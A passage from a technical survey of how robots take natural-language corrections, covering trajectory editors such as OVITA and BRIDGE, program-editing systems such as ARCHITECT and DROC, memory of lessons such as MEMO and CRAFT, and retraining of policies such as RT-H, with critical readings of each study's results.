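The last constraint wouldn't prevent the cassette error, because x_ref is the path after the edit. The obstacle formula also gives less clearance than the specified margin. With a radius of 10 centimetres and a margin of 5, it allows waypoints as close as √125 ≈ 11.2 centimetres to the centre, only 1.2 centimetres from the surface. Adding the radius and margin before squaring would give the full 5 centimetres.

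Suppose the arm passes the vase on a straight path with seven evenly spaced waypoints, and the code reduces the speed at the middle three from 0.5 to 0.1 m/s. The ends are fixed and no other constraint applies, so the quadratic program changes only the speeds, not the positions.

| Waypoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (nearest the vase) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed (m/s) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
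| After the code | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repaired, λ_smooth = λ_dev | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Repaired, λ_smooth = 0.1 × λ_dev | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

With equal weights, the arm passes the vase at nearly twice the requested speed, because 0.1 m/s is only a preference in the quadratic program and the only strict speed limit is the robot's general maximum. OVITA automatically searches for weights that keep the deviation small, which should reduce the excess speed. A separate strict limit for the waypoints near the vase would prevent it.

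The solver can also fail to find any path when constraints conflict. The program replaces the sphere with a flat boundary on the side where the waypoint already is, which makes the obstacle constraint linear. If a workspace limit blocks that side, there is no solution, even if the other side of the vase is clear. This failure is easy to detect. Maurya, Ghosh and Prakash (2025), in *Trajectory Adaptation Using Large Language Models*, describe an earlier version without the repair step and acknowledge that its edits could match the wording of a correction but leave the path jerky.

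### How well the generated edits worked

Maurya and colleagues tested OVITA on 230 trajectories: 75 with simple instructions from LaTTe's dataset, 75 with more complex or numerical instructions, and 80 for particular robots. They ran it with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Of the 30 participants, half were robotics experts. One participant could refine each edited path with further remarks, and another then rated it from 1 to 5. The 690 ratings work out to one per trajectory per model. The average success rate was 81.4%, counting a rating of 4 or 5 as a success.

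That figure probably includes some paths that took more than one attempt, and follow-up remarks raised the success rate with all three models. The raters also saw an explanation of the code, which may have influenced them. Even so, OVITA scored significantly higher than LaTTe and ExTraCT on both the simple and the complex instructions. ExTraCT came last on the complex ones, which is expected because it has eight edits. Its weight w was also between 0.1 and 0.5 in this test, down from 1.0 in the original experiments, so its edits would have been smaller.

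About 7% of the generated programs didn't run. Others ran but misjudged words such as "very" and "relatively slower".

OVITA took 12.3 seconds on average, compared with 3.2 for LaTTe and 0.4 for ExTraCT. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels about 6 metres in that time, so OVITA was suitable for reviewing a path before the robot set off but too slow to correct a moving arm. Newer models may well be faster.

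### Which path the next remark refers to

Suppose the owner says "move 10 centimetres to the left", looks at the new path and says "make it 5". Applying the second remark to the original path gives the intended shift of 5 centimetres, but applying it to the edited path adds another 5, for a total of 15. "A bit more", by contrast, has to apply to the edited path.

In OVITA, the user chooses between "original" and "current". With "original", the system appends the new remark to the first instruction and applies fresh code to the untouched path. With "current", it applies the new code to the edited path. This solution is simple, but the user has to understand the choice and make it every time. The wrong choice can make a change too large or erase an earlier edit.

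### Editors published since OVITA

LaTTe and ExTraCT treat each object as a point. This can be badly wrong for a large object, because "stay close to the table" becomes "stay close to the table's centre". *GELATO* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) fits simple shapes such as boxes and cylinders to the objects and measures distance from the nearest surface. When a real arm was told to move close to a book, it hit the book in the version that used points but approached without touching it in the version that used shapes. GELATO also slowed the arm along the whole length of a toy aeroplane instead of only near its middle.

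When a user makes several requests at once, GELATO tries different strategies, such as applying them together or one after another. A program then checks the five waypoints nearest the object to see whether the path moved the right way or its speed changed as requested. If every strategy fails, the system adjusts its settings and tries again, for up to three rounds. Ten people rated GELATO's edits higher on average than LaTTe's. But the check seems to test only the direction of the change, so slowing from 0.50 to 0.49 m/s beside the vase would presumably pass.

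Response times also improved. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BRIDGE, a system for robots that feed, wash or scratch people. GPT-4.1 writes only a few numerical settings, such as "speed near the wrist: 0.5", and ordinary software edits the waypoints. The robot pauses for 1.7 seconds on average while the system processes a correction. Each correction applies to the already edited path, and the user can say "undo that" to reverse the last one.

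BRIDGE multiplies the speed at each waypoint by

1 + (k − 1) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance to the body part, σ is 7 centimetres, and k is 0.5 for a plain "slower". The arm moves at half speed on contact. At 15 centimetres, the same formula slows it by only about 5%. This makes sense for a robot washing someone's arm, but for passing a vase, a programmer would need to increase σ.

Eighteen people aged 74 to 90 used BRIDGE successfully. They also tried a version in which the robot paused after each remark and then continued exactly as before. They noticed the lack of change when directing the scratching tool to a marked spot. But when they asked for more or less force during washing, they reported about as much success as with the working system. Ratings alone are therefore weak evidence that small edits work when people can feel but not see them, and anything the robot announces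 about what it has changed must be accurate.

Other recent systems edit a compact description of the motion instead of its individual waypoints. In *Language Movement Primitives* (2026), models set the parameters of a formula whose path always ends at the goal, so a bad shape parameter can produce a bad route without changing where it ends. In the cassette edit, a mistake could also change the endpoint.

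*MOMO* (Knauer, Fiorini et al., 2026) restricts the language model further. The model can't write code. It can only choose from tools that developers have tested, such as changing speed, adding a point the path must pass through or avoiding an object, and each tool has limits on its settings. One of the paper's examples is "Go slower near the box", so the vase sentence should be easy. The tools modify a motion model learned from demonstrations, so a correction can become part of the skill instead of applying to only one path.

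MOMO argues that OVITA gives up safety for flexibility. That seems fair for the generated code, though OVITA's repair step imposes limits on the final path. With MOMO, however, a request for a spiral fails until a developer writes a tool for it. MOMO also presents less evidence, mainly observations of visitors at a 2025 trade fair. Visitors preferred to speak when they wanted the robot to avoid a box, pushed the arm for small adjustments, and often used the screen to compare the path before and after a change.

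## Revising skill plans and robot programs

Some corrections require changing the program that chooses the robot's actions, rather than the shape or speed of a path. A better path won't help if the robot tries to put a cup in a cupboard before opening the door, or picks up the wrong cup. The correction has to change a step, the order of the steps, or an argument, which is a value the program passes to one of the robot's functions.

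Suppose a robot fails to lift a wide bowl and its owner says "pick it up from the rim". *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents ARCHITECT, a system built around corrections like this one. The program below is invented but uses ARCHITECT's function names, with distances in metres.

```
# Before
set_gripper_width(0.085)
grasp = detect_objects("bowl")
move_ee_to_pose(grasp)
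set_gripper_width(0.0)
move_ee_to_rel_pose({"x": 0, "y": 0, "z": 0.1})

# After "pick it up from the rim"
set_gripper_width(0.085)
grasp = detect_objects("rim of the bowl")
move_ee_to_pose(grasp)
set_gripper_width(0.0)
move_ee_to_rel_pose({"x": 0, "y": 0, "z": 0.1})
```

The function `detect_objects` finds the named object in the camera image and returns a position for grasping it. The gripper opens only 8.5 centimetres, so it can't close around the bowl, but it can pinch the rim. The correction changes one argument and leaves the other four lines the same. "Take the spoon out first" would add steps before these lines, and "not that bowl" would change the same argument to describe a different object.

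The edit is this small only because `detect_objects` accepts any description, not just names from a fixed list. Editing the program is therefore the right choice when the robot already has a function that can do what the speaker wants but the program calls it incorrectly.

### When speakers correct themselves

People also correct their own mistakes. Someone might say "Go to the Beta desk" and then "Actually, go to the Alpha desk". Without "actually", the second sentence would be a further instruction, and the robot would visit both desks. *Do this instead* (Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2022) handles such cases with DIARC, a symbolic architecture that represents instructions, actions and the state of the world as logical expressions. Ordinary software can compare and edit these expressions without a large language model.

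The parser looks for one of 11 phrases, such as "actually", "sorry" or "I mean", at the start or end of a sentence. It then checks that the sentence shares some structure with the previous one. This check keeps "Wait for me to give you the block" from counting as a correction, even though "wait" is on the list. The bowl owner's sentence contains none of the 11 phrases, so the parser would treat it as a new instruction.

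A short correction usually leaves out most of the instruction it changes. DIARC recovers the missing parts by giving every phrase a type. "Retrieve the block from the Alpha desk" becomes `retrieveFrom(block, AlphaDesk)`, with an object and a location. When the person adds "Actually, use the Beta desk", the new phrase is a location, so it replaces the Alpha desk, and the block remains the object to retrieve.

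The timing of the correction determines what else has to happen. If the person is still teaching a routine, the program deletes the wrong step so that the robot doesn't learn to drive to one desk, cancel and drive to the other. If the robot is already moving but hasn't changed anything around it, stopping and substituting the new goal is enough. If it has changed something, it may have to undo the change. In one demonstration, an arm had put a soda on a plate for meal number three when the operator asked for meal number one. DIARC compared the facts about the plate with the new goal and found that `on(plate, soda)` conflicted. It then set a temporary goal of `not(on(plate, soda))`, and a planner worked out how to take the soda off before the arm started the new meal.

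To check these interpretations, Thierauf and colleagues showed 30 people pictures and pairs of instructions and asked them to click on what the speaker wanted. The people's choices matched DIARC's in 997 of 1,080 cases, or 92%. At least seven of the 36 questions contained no correction, which makes agreement easier. DIARC also received a list of the objects, so it didn't have to detect them visually. Agreement was lowest, at 79%, for pairs like "Move down" and "Move up instead", where the listener has to decide whether to undo the first move before making the second.

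Replacing only the corrected phrase fails when the correction also changes the rest of the instruction. If somebody says "use the hammer on the screw" and then "actually, use the screwdriver", the robot also needs to turn the tool instead of striking with it. Undoing an action fails when its effect is permanent, as with a broken vase. An owner can usually see which kind of failure has happened. If the robot carries out both instructions in turn, it didn't recognize the second as a correction. If it uses the right tool in the wrong way, it changed the tool but not the action that depends on it.

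### Telling a bad plan from a bad skill

DROC (Zha et al., 2023) uses GPT-4 to interpret a person's corrections. In the main example, a one-armed robot has to put scissors in a closed drawer and starts by reaching for the scissors. The person corrects the plan by saying "You should open the drawer first". When the robot then misses the drawer handle, the person corrects the skill by saying "Move a little bit to the right".

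GPT-4 classifies a correction as high-level if it concerns a constraint or preference, and as low-level if it concerns a gripper position or a fact about an object. For a high-level correction, GPT-4 uses the correction, the current skill and the old plan to write a new plan. For a low-level one, it first decides which part of the history the correction depends on. "Keep going" depends on the last movement, "Now you can continue" depends on what the robot was originally doing, and "Move right a little bit" depends on neither. The program then adds only the relevant part to the prompt, because GPT-4 tends to overlook that part when given the full history.

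When a user says "move forward a bit" while the robot is opening a drawer, they usually mean towards the drawer, so DROC gives GPT-4 the direction the drawer faces.

A wrong classification can be hard to spot. If GPT-4 misclassified "You should open the drawer first" as a low-level remark, it might write a motion that opens the drawer and then go back to the old plan. The scissors would end up in the drawer, but the robot would make the same mistake the next day. Zha and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4 classified corrections correctly, but they do report that, in the first round on a real Franka arm, DROC needed less than half the number of corrections that Code as Policies needed. Code as Policies treated every correction as a new instruction. Three coauthors gave the corrections, and they presumably knew what sort of remark the system could use.

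### Finding the line that failed

A person watching the robot can see that the bowl slipped but usually can't see the program. ARCHITECT therefore gives its language model, Claude Opus 4.6, an execution trace along with the correction. The model uses this record of the program's run to find the line or function call that caused the failure. In the bowl example, the trace would show the gripper closing almost completely with nothing in it, which would point to the grasp rather than the lift.

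The model must also build its programs from small named functions, such as one for grasping and one for placing, so that it can rewrite the grasping function without changing the others. This is sensible engineering, but Chen and colleagues report no test of the system without traces, so it is unknown how much the traces contribute.

The researchers tested ARCHITECT on eight tasks with a real Franka arm, with ten trials per task. They compared corrections written by people with those written by a vision-language model. They also tested Code as Policies and π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence.

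| Task | Human corrections | Model-written corrections | Code as Policies | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana onto plate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Block into basket | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Baseball into bucket | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Apple and bread into bowl | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Bread out of a cluttered box | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Close a drawer | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
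| Fold a cloth into a triangle | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Uncover a banana and put it on a plate | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Human corrections made no difference on the two easiest tasks, where π0.5 did better than either version of ARCHITECT. They mattered most when the robot had to handle several objects or reach into clutter. Chen and colleagues plausibly attribute this to what people can see and know. When the depth camera misjudges a height, the gripper lets go too far above the surface. A person beside the table sees the gap at once, but a model often can't detect it from a camera image. People also know things the image doesn't contain, such as that a baseball slips if the gripper closes too fast.

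However, experts wrote the benchmark corrections. They watched up to five attempts at each task and gave a correction after each one, and only the final program was scored, over ten trials. The 0.81 therefore shows what ARCHITECT can do with a knowledgeable teacher. Code as Policies and π0.5 received no corrections, so the fairest comparison is between the first two columns. Small differences in the table are also not very reliable. For cloth folding with model-written corrections, the published share of goal conditions met is 0.62, which is lower than the success rate of 0.70 and shouldn't be possible.

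Failures usually came from the ready-made program that proposes grasps. A correction can change the description passed to such a program, as in the bowl example, or shift the result by a few centimetres, but it can't make the program better at finding grasps. If the owner has to give much the same correction for every new object, the fault is probably in the skill and not in the code that calls it.

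### Storing a correction and finding it again

Editing the program fixes the current task. To do better on later tasks, the system also has to decide what to keep from the correction, which is harder than saving the user's words. Once the drawer has moved, "a little bit to the right" is useless, but the grasp position that finally worked may be useful long afterward.

After each skill or plan, DROC prompts GPT-4 to identify what kinds of knowledge might carry over to similar tasks, then to extract the values. From plans it keeps constraints ("the robot can only grasp one thing at a time") and preferences. From skills it keeps parameters such as the grasp position and how far to pull. When a new task arrives, GPT-4 picks the past tasks with a similar meaning, and an image model finds the one whose object looks most similar. The visual comparison matters because two drawers can share a name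 but need different grasps, as when one has a knob and the other a horizontal handle.

Zha and colleagues compared this with a version that only retrieved old plans. They ran three trials per scenario, using tasks related to the ones the robot had practised.

| What the new task required | Corrections with DROC | Corrections with saved plans |
|---|---|---|
| A user's preference | 0.5 | 1 |
| Knowing what is feasible | 0.67 | 1.33 |
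| Common sense | 0 | 1.5 |
| A fact about the scene | 0.5 | 1.5 |

ARCHITECT stores corrections as short documents with instructions and sample code. One participant told it to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf, and not to let go too high or finish while still holding the box. Claude turned this into a skill called "Guarded Place on Surface". The robot moves to roughly the right place, descends by up to 25 centimetres until it detects a force of 5 newtons, and only then opens the gripper. The skill covers any grasped object and any shelf, table or tray, although the correction was only about a pasta box.

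In that study, six people taught the robot to stand a cup upright on a table and then a pasta box on a shelf. With an empty library, the system needed an average of 4.67 corrections per trial. With the skills from the participant's own earlier session, it needed 0.83, and three of the six people gave none. When nobody could correct the robot during the second task, it succeeded for four of the six people with the stored skills and for none without them.

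Both people whose robots still failed had given only one correction on the first task. The grasping program is unpredictable, so a robot can succeed by luck, receive no correction and learn nothing about how to avoid later failures. A short list of stored lessons may therefore mean only that few failures happened while somebody was watching. The two tasks were also deliberately similar, so the study doesn't show that lessons about cups and boxes help with a different task, such as folding towels.

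ARCHITECT loads its whole skill library into the prompt before writing each program, which works when there are only a few skills. *SkillComposer* (2026) checks generated programs before running them and saves reusable pieces of the accepted ones. It warns that the model may use its skills less well as their number grows, and suggests retrieving only the relevant ones, as DROC does.

### From many remarks to one skill

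Retrieval becomes harder when people have given much the same correction 50 times, with a few contradictions. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called MEMO. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first paraphrases each correction to remove overly specific details. For instance, a remark giving exact coordinates for grabbing a door handle becomes "move to the door handle". MEMO then files the result under the action and object concerned. When a subtask succeeds, it also saves the code, replacing the fixed numbers with parameters.

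To find entries for a new subtask, MEMO scores each one by

score = [λ₁ · cos(new action, stored action) + λ₂ · cos(new object, stored object)] / (λ₁ + λ₂)

where cos measures how similar two phrases are in meaning. A larger λ₁ favours advice about the same action on other objects, such as opening a fridge when the task is to open an oven. A larger λ₂ favours advice about the same object.

Between sessions, MEMO groups entries filed under the same action and object, and the language model condenses each group. The model also receives the saved code and drops advice that disagrees with it, because that code has already worked. Several remarks about toaster and fridge doors can become a few sentences and one `open_door` function that takes the handle's position and the door's size. Comparing advice with working code is a good test for advice about physics, but it could delete a correct remark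 about an unusual door if the code had only opened ordinary ones.

Christie and colleagues collected 224 corrections from 20 people on 20 simulated tasks. On five new tasks, without further help, MEMO succeeded 78% of the time and the next-best method 42%. The paper gives the score of its DROC-based comparison as 40% in one place and 28% in another, both well below MEMO's. In the pouring task, removing the condensing step reduced success from 100% to 40% because the robot retrieved irrelevant advice.

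The same skillbook then guided a real arm, with people allowed to give up to five corrections per attempt. MEMO succeeded in 88% of attempts, compared with 84% without condensing and 60% for the DROC-based system. Each system made only 25 attempts, so 88% and 84% differ by one success. But condensing reduced the average number of corrections from 2.2 to 1.52, so condensing seems to matter most when nobody can give corrections.

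### Writing down where a lesson applies

A stored sentence such as "pick bowls up from the rim" doesn't mention the bowl that prompted it. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Physical Experience*, keep that information in a separate set of fields. They call their approach context-space adaptation, meaning that the text given to a model changes while its parameters stay fixed. In their system, LEXP, GPT-6 Astra controls a two-armed robot and writes lessons from the robot's own attempts. The format would suit spoken corrections just as well. Here is how it might record the bowl:

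| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Lesson | Closing around the whole bowl failed; pinching the rim held |
| Applicability | Empty bowls wider than the gripper; not full ones |
| Use | Choosing where to grasp |
| Limits and counterevidence | Tried once, with a ceramic bowl |
| Unresolved | The second grasp was also slower, which may have helped |
| Evidence | Attempts 14 and 15 |
| Revises | Lesson 3, "grasp bowls across the middle" |

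The last field removes the older lesson from the active list but records where the new one came from. At each step, the model checks whether a lesson's conditions fit the scene, and the prompt has it rely on the camera if a lesson conflicts with what the camera shows. Another prompt has the model select lessons for the next attempt and keep each one's limits, so that a local result isn't treated as a general rule.

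In one sequence, the robot was moving bread with tongs and couldn't see their tips. It took 333 seconds to begin turning the tongs for a better view. It saved a lesson that led it to inspect the tips with the camera on its free wrist after 88 and 83 seconds in the next two attempts.

Across 12 real tasks, LEXP succeeded in 23 of 36 trials. Astra succeeded in 19 when it had only the raw history of the current attempt, and in 2 with no history. LEXP's four extra successes over raw history all came from three tasks: moving the bread, sorting objects into containers and searching drawers. On the other nine tasks, both scored 16 out of 27. Zeng and colleagues tested stored lessons on only those three tasks, where removing the lessons cut success from 7 of 9 trials to 3. Stored lessons probably help with long tasks, but this test likely overstates how much they help in general. The researchers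 also showed that Astra follows spoken-style feedback during a task, but didn't test whether lessons drawn from such feedback last.

### How far "not there" reaches

Suppose a robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of the table, and a person says "Not there." The person could be objecting to the laptop or to the edge. If somebody then moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the original spot becomes acceptable under the first reading but not the second. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to define a correction's reach, the set of situations it should apply to. The same question arises when FLEX broadens "laptop" to "electronics".

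CRAFT doesn't ask a language model to guess the reach. It keeps a memory of past verdicts and about 1,800 possible rules, such as "not near the laptop". If the robot has already received a verdict on the same action in an almost identical scene, memory decides. Otherwise the program mixes the predictions, giving each source a weight that depends on how well it predicted earlier verdicts:

weight ∝ starting weight × product of the probabilities it gave to the verdicts that followed

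As a made-up example, suppose memory and the rules start with equal weights. The rules gave a probability of 0.8 to each of the last five verdicts, and memory gave 0.5. Their weights become 0.91 and 0.09. If the rules now put the chance that the old spot is acceptable at 0.9 and memory puts it at 0.2, the mixture gives 0.84, and the robot puts the glass there. (The full system has a third predictor for requirements that the rules can't express.)

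CRAFT also keeps separate records of whether a movement worked and whether the person approved of it. If the glass slips from the gripper, the robot shouldn't conclude that the spot was forbidden. A movement can also work without being what the person wanted. In one simulated comparison, the robot physically completed 108 of 120 jobs, but only 96 met the unstated requirement.

CRAFT's method was tested on 150 simulated sites, earning one point for each acceptable action and losing one for each unacceptable action. In new situations, it averaged 0.56 points per job, compared with 0.49 for memory alone. In repeated situations, it averaged 0.65, compared with 0.60. These gains are modest, and the feedback was simulated and limited to yes or no. A person who says "not next to the laptop" directly provides most of the information that CRAFT has to infer from such feedback.

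The pasta-box skill shows how a language model can write a rule that is too broad. It includes a note never to end the task while still grasping, which is right for putting things down but wrong for a request like "hold this torch for me". Claude would probably interpret the note correctly because it is inside a skill about placing, but every skill goes into every prompt and nothing else restricts the note. As with an over-broad feature in a cost function, the sign of this problem is that the owner starts correcting behavior that used to be fine.

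### Lessons that conflict or go out of date

In its tests, DROC learned that "White shelf is full", which stops being true as soon as somebody takes a book away. DROC has GPT-4 update the state of objects after each skill, but the robot may not be the one that removes the book. LEXP's rule of trusting the camera over the lesson would handle this case if the shelf is in view.

Changes in preference are harder to detect because a camera cannot show that the owner has changed their mind. When a requirement changed without warning and situations repeated, CRAFT's method scored slightly below plain memory (0.298 against 0.317) because it relied on approvals that no longer held. Zhang and colleagues then added a rule that deletes old approvals of an action when the person rejects it in a matching situation. The rule closed only about 5% of the gap to a robot that knew the true requirement.

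Zhang and colleagues compared CRAFT's method with a version of *CarryOn* (2026), a system that keeps revisable memories of users and scenes, in simulated tasks with a pushing robot. CRAFT's method completed more jobs acceptably while requirements stayed fixed (56 of 60, against 49), but the *CarryOn* version did better after a change (22 of 30, against 17). The sample is small, and the *CarryOn* version failed nine jobs across the whole test because of a time limit. Still, the result fits the idea that a system should be able to replace a lesson outright, as LEXP's "revises" field does, instead of waiting for new evidence to outweigh it. ARCHITECT's paper describes no procedure for handling two skills that contradict each other, so Claude receives both and has to choose between them.

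### Lessons from other people

DROC files knowledge under the name of the task, and it can retrieve user preferences for any task. In one example from the paper, the user prefers milk to Coke. The published design doesn't record which user holds a preference, so a guest who asks for a drink might get milk. MEMO pools corrections from everyone, and its check against working code can't settle a difference in taste, because pouring either drink works. In ARCHITECT's study, each participant used only their own library, which avoids the problem but provides no evidence about shared libraries.

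Of these systems, *CarryOn* addresses this most directly, by keeping user memories separate from scene memories. The robot can then use what it learns about a cupboard for the whole household and apply a preference only to the person who stated it. It still has to recognise who is speaking and sort each remark into the right memory. "Pick it up from the rim" could mean that the bowl is too wide for the gripper, which is true for everyone. It could also mean that this owner doesn't want the gripper touching the inside of a clean bowl.

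## Correcting a trained policy that has no explicit cost

The edits described so far change something an engineer can find and read, such as a cost weight, a waypoint or a line of code. But a trained policy is usually a neural network that has learned to copy demonstrations, and no single parameter in it controls its speed near the vase. The parameters that make it pass the vase too fast also determine how it grasps, lifts and pours.

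Many policies accept a sentence as input, so one can try giving the policy the correction in place of the task. This often fails because the policy's training sentences named tasks ("put the cup on the tray"), not adjustments. *Hi Robot* (2025) reports that a single-network policy didn't react to remarks made during a task. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) points out that two instructions with nearly the same meaning can produce very different motions. One way to check whether a policy responds to corrections is to give it one and then its opposite. If the arm moves the same way both times, the words have no effect. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) generates inverted corrections of this kind.

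Engineers can correct a policy that has no explicit cost by training it to take corrections as input, retraining it on the corrections people give, or leaving it frozen and adding an adjustment to its actions.

### Changing what a joystick does

LILAC, the 2023 system of Cui and colleagues, takes corrections as input while the user steers the arm. A joystick has two axes, but a gripper can move in six ways, three for position and three for orientation. LILAC's network turns the scene and the latest sentence into a matrix B with six rows and two columns, and

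gripper movement = B × joystick position

Each column of B is the movement that one joystick axis produces. After the instruction "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick down brings the gripper to the book. If the book reaches the shelf at the wrong angle, the user says "tilt down a little bit", which changes B so that pushing left tilts the gripper.

The researchers recorded demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand, so they had no joystick positions to learn from. They trained a second small network to compress each six-number movement into two numbers, and adjusted B until multiplying it by those two numbers reproduced the movement. Training used only 50 demonstrations of whole tasks, plus correction examples collected in under two hours. GPT-3 sorted sentences into those that depend on the scene ("towards the blue marker") and those that don't ("to the left").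 The network doesn't use the scene for the second kind, so one example of "to the left" is enough for every arrangement of objects.

Twelve people used LILAC on a real Franka arm for tasks such as opening a drawer by a small knob. They completed significantly more tasks with it than with the same joystick method without corrections, and significantly more than a policy trained on the same demonstrations completed on its own. The comparison with the autonomous policy is a little unfair, since LILAC's users did much of the work themselves. Some of them also stayed in correction mode for most of the task and moved the arm one axis at a time, the tedious control that LILAC was supposed to replace.

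The network encodes only the latest sentence, so it can't interpret "no, the other way". Users also differed on whether "tilt" was relative to their own viewpoint or the robot's. A sentence can redirect the arm but can't slow it down, because the program makes the columns of B perpendicular and gives each a length of 1, so the size of the movement depends only on how far the user pushes the stick. For the vase, the user would push more gently. LILAC therefore suits somebody who already drives an arm by joystick, perhaps from a wheelchair, but not an owner who wants to speak once and walk away.

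### Steering with short phrases

Two systems from 2024 let the robot work alone until somebody speaks. Both divide the policy into a part that chooses a short phrase and a part that turns the phrase into movement, so a person can correct the robot by replacing the phrase.

Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *RT-H*, use one large vision-language model for both parts. At each step the model first predicts a phrase such as "move arm forward" from the camera image and the task. It then predicts the action from the image, the task and the phrase:

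P(phrase, action | image, task) = P(phrase | image, task) × P(action | image, task, phrase)

If the gripper starts to close too early, the person types "move arm forward" and the model uses that phrase instead of its own. The second step also uses the image and the task, so the same words can produce different movements. Given "move arm left", the robot carried an oatmeal packet to a spot above a bowl in one task and fitted a lid onto a jar in another.

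Software generated the training phrases by naming the directions in which the arm moved most during each recorded movement. This produced more than 2,500 phrases without human labelling, which the researchers had found inconsistent. The phrases include directions and rotations but no speeds, so RT-H has no phrase for "slow down". Belkhale and colleagues mention "move arm forward slowly" as a possible refinement, but finer phrases would be harder for the model to predict.

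*Yell At Your Robot* controls a two-armed robot with two networks. The upper network selects a phrase every four seconds based on recent camera images, and the lower one moves the joints. To correct the robot, a person says "stop" and then a new phrase, which overrides the upper network's choice.

Its phrases are more varied because people supplied them. Operators said what they were about to do, then did it by remote control, and software matched the words to the movements. The data for packing a bag contained about 1,200 different phrases. Operators pressed one foot pedal for an instruction and another for a correction, so the software could delete the movement just before each correction. Otherwise the robot might have learned to make the mistake as well as to recover from it. If some operators had narrated slow movements, "slow down" could work here, though the owner would have to say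 it at the right moment on every trip.

### Turning corrections into training data

Both systems save the corrections with the camera images from the same moments, and use them to retrain the upper network, which chooses phrases. Nobody has to demonstrate a movement, because the rest of the system can already perform it. After retraining, the robot corrects itself. In the bag-packing task, for example, the upper network began to choose "open the gripper wider" before trying a grasp again.

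This approach could suit the vase sentence better than most other approaches, provided the lower part can move the robot slowly. The network chooses the phrase based on the camera image, so it could learn to choose "slower" whenever a vase is close, even after somebody has moved the vase. Neither paper tests a correction with a condition like this.

Belkhale and colleagues collected 30 corrected episodes for each of eight tasks, including opening a pistachio jar and pulling a napkin from a dispenser. They compared RT-H with a version of RT-2 retrained on corrections that people gave by remote control. RT-2 is an earlier policy that predicts actions directly.

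| What the researchers retrained | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| RT-H, choice of phrase only | 40% | 63% |
| RT-H, choice of phrase and actions | 40% | About 49% |
| RT-2, actions | 25% | 13% |

RT-2 got worse, possibly because the remote-control movements were few and too unlike its original training data. The two policies differed before correction and each went through only one round, so this doesn't prove that words are better than remote control in general. But the first two rows come from the same policy and the same corrections, and they suggest that it is better not to retrain the actions. When the researchers retrained them too, RT-H learned from its own imperfect movements and sometimes almost stopped moving after grasping a lid.

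RT-H got worse on one task after retraining. It grasped the oatmeal packet but then kept choosing "close gripper", probably because that phrase was too common in the corrections. RT-H can display its current phrase, so this kind of error is easy to find.

*Yell At Your Robot* measured success at each stage of three long tasks, with 20 trials per evaluation. The ranges below cover the stages.

| Task | Gain with live corrections | Gain after retraining, with nobody speaking |
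|---|---|---|
| Packing three objects into a bag | 25–50 points | 20–45 points |
| Making a bag of trail mix | 30–45 points | 15–20 points |
| Cleaning a plate | 15–25 points | 15–25 points |

Before any corrections, the robot never got all three objects into the bag. On two of the tasks, the retrained robot did nearly as well as one with a person correcting it. Even with a person choosing the phrases, success was far from perfect, so many of the remaining failures must have come from the lower network. The researchers also tried GPT-4V, a 2023 model, as the upper network, but it did poorly. For example, one of its instructions was to lower a gripper that was already touching the table.

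These results suggest that corrections are the right remedy when the phrase is wrong. They won't help if the phrase is right but the arm still overshoots the bowl, in which case the lower part needs new demonstrations. Retraining is worthwhile for a mistake the robot makes every day, but it is too slow for teaching the robot to avoid a vase that will be on the sideboard for one evening.

### Choosing the phrase with a newer model

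General vision-language models have since become much better at the upper network's task. In *Hi Robot*, such a model turns open-ended remarks such as "leave the rest" or "I also want a KitKat" into new commands for the lower-level policy. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy designed to be steerable. Kwon and colleagues list it among the policies trained to follow coaching.

Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoachSI*, removed the person from the training loop. They studied simulated kitchen robots that could perform each step of a long task but stalled partway through, for instance by picking up a mug and then doing nothing. A frozen model, Qwen3.8-27B, received the camera images and gave the policy the next step instead of the whole task. In tests on 500 stalled states, naming the correct next step made the policy 4.6 times as likely to complete it, but the chance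 was still only about 13%, up from about 3%. Naming the wrong step was worse than repeating the original instruction.

The researchers then retrained the policy on the successful coached runs, replacing the coach's words with the original task instruction. This raised success without a coach from 47.4% to 59.3% on 18 tasks, or to 56.8% when the coach had worked only from camera images. Retraining on the same amount of human demonstrations gave 49.4%. As in *Yell At Your Robot*, the researchers kept frozen the part of the policy that produces movements.

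Keeping the coach during the task, without retraining the policy, reduced success to 41.9%. The coach rescued 28.7% of the episodes that the policy failed alone, which added about 15 points. Coaching must therefore have also cut about 21 points from episodes that the policy had completed alone, although some of those would have failed on a rerun even without the coach. Frequent interruptions can evidently harm a policy that would otherwise succeed, and an owner who interrupts often might have the same effect.

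The phrase that sounds most natural to a person may not be the one a robot policy responds to, so Jeong and colleagues trained a small language model to choose the instructions for a frozen π0.5 policy as it works. Another model first generated plausible phrases by describing videos of the robot. GPT-5.4 then wrote 16 variations on each sequence of phrases, the robot tried them, and the small model learned from the sequences that helped most.

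A separate part of the network predicts how much the new words will improve on the original instruction. The robot uses them only if the prediction exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set using cases where the new words had done harm:

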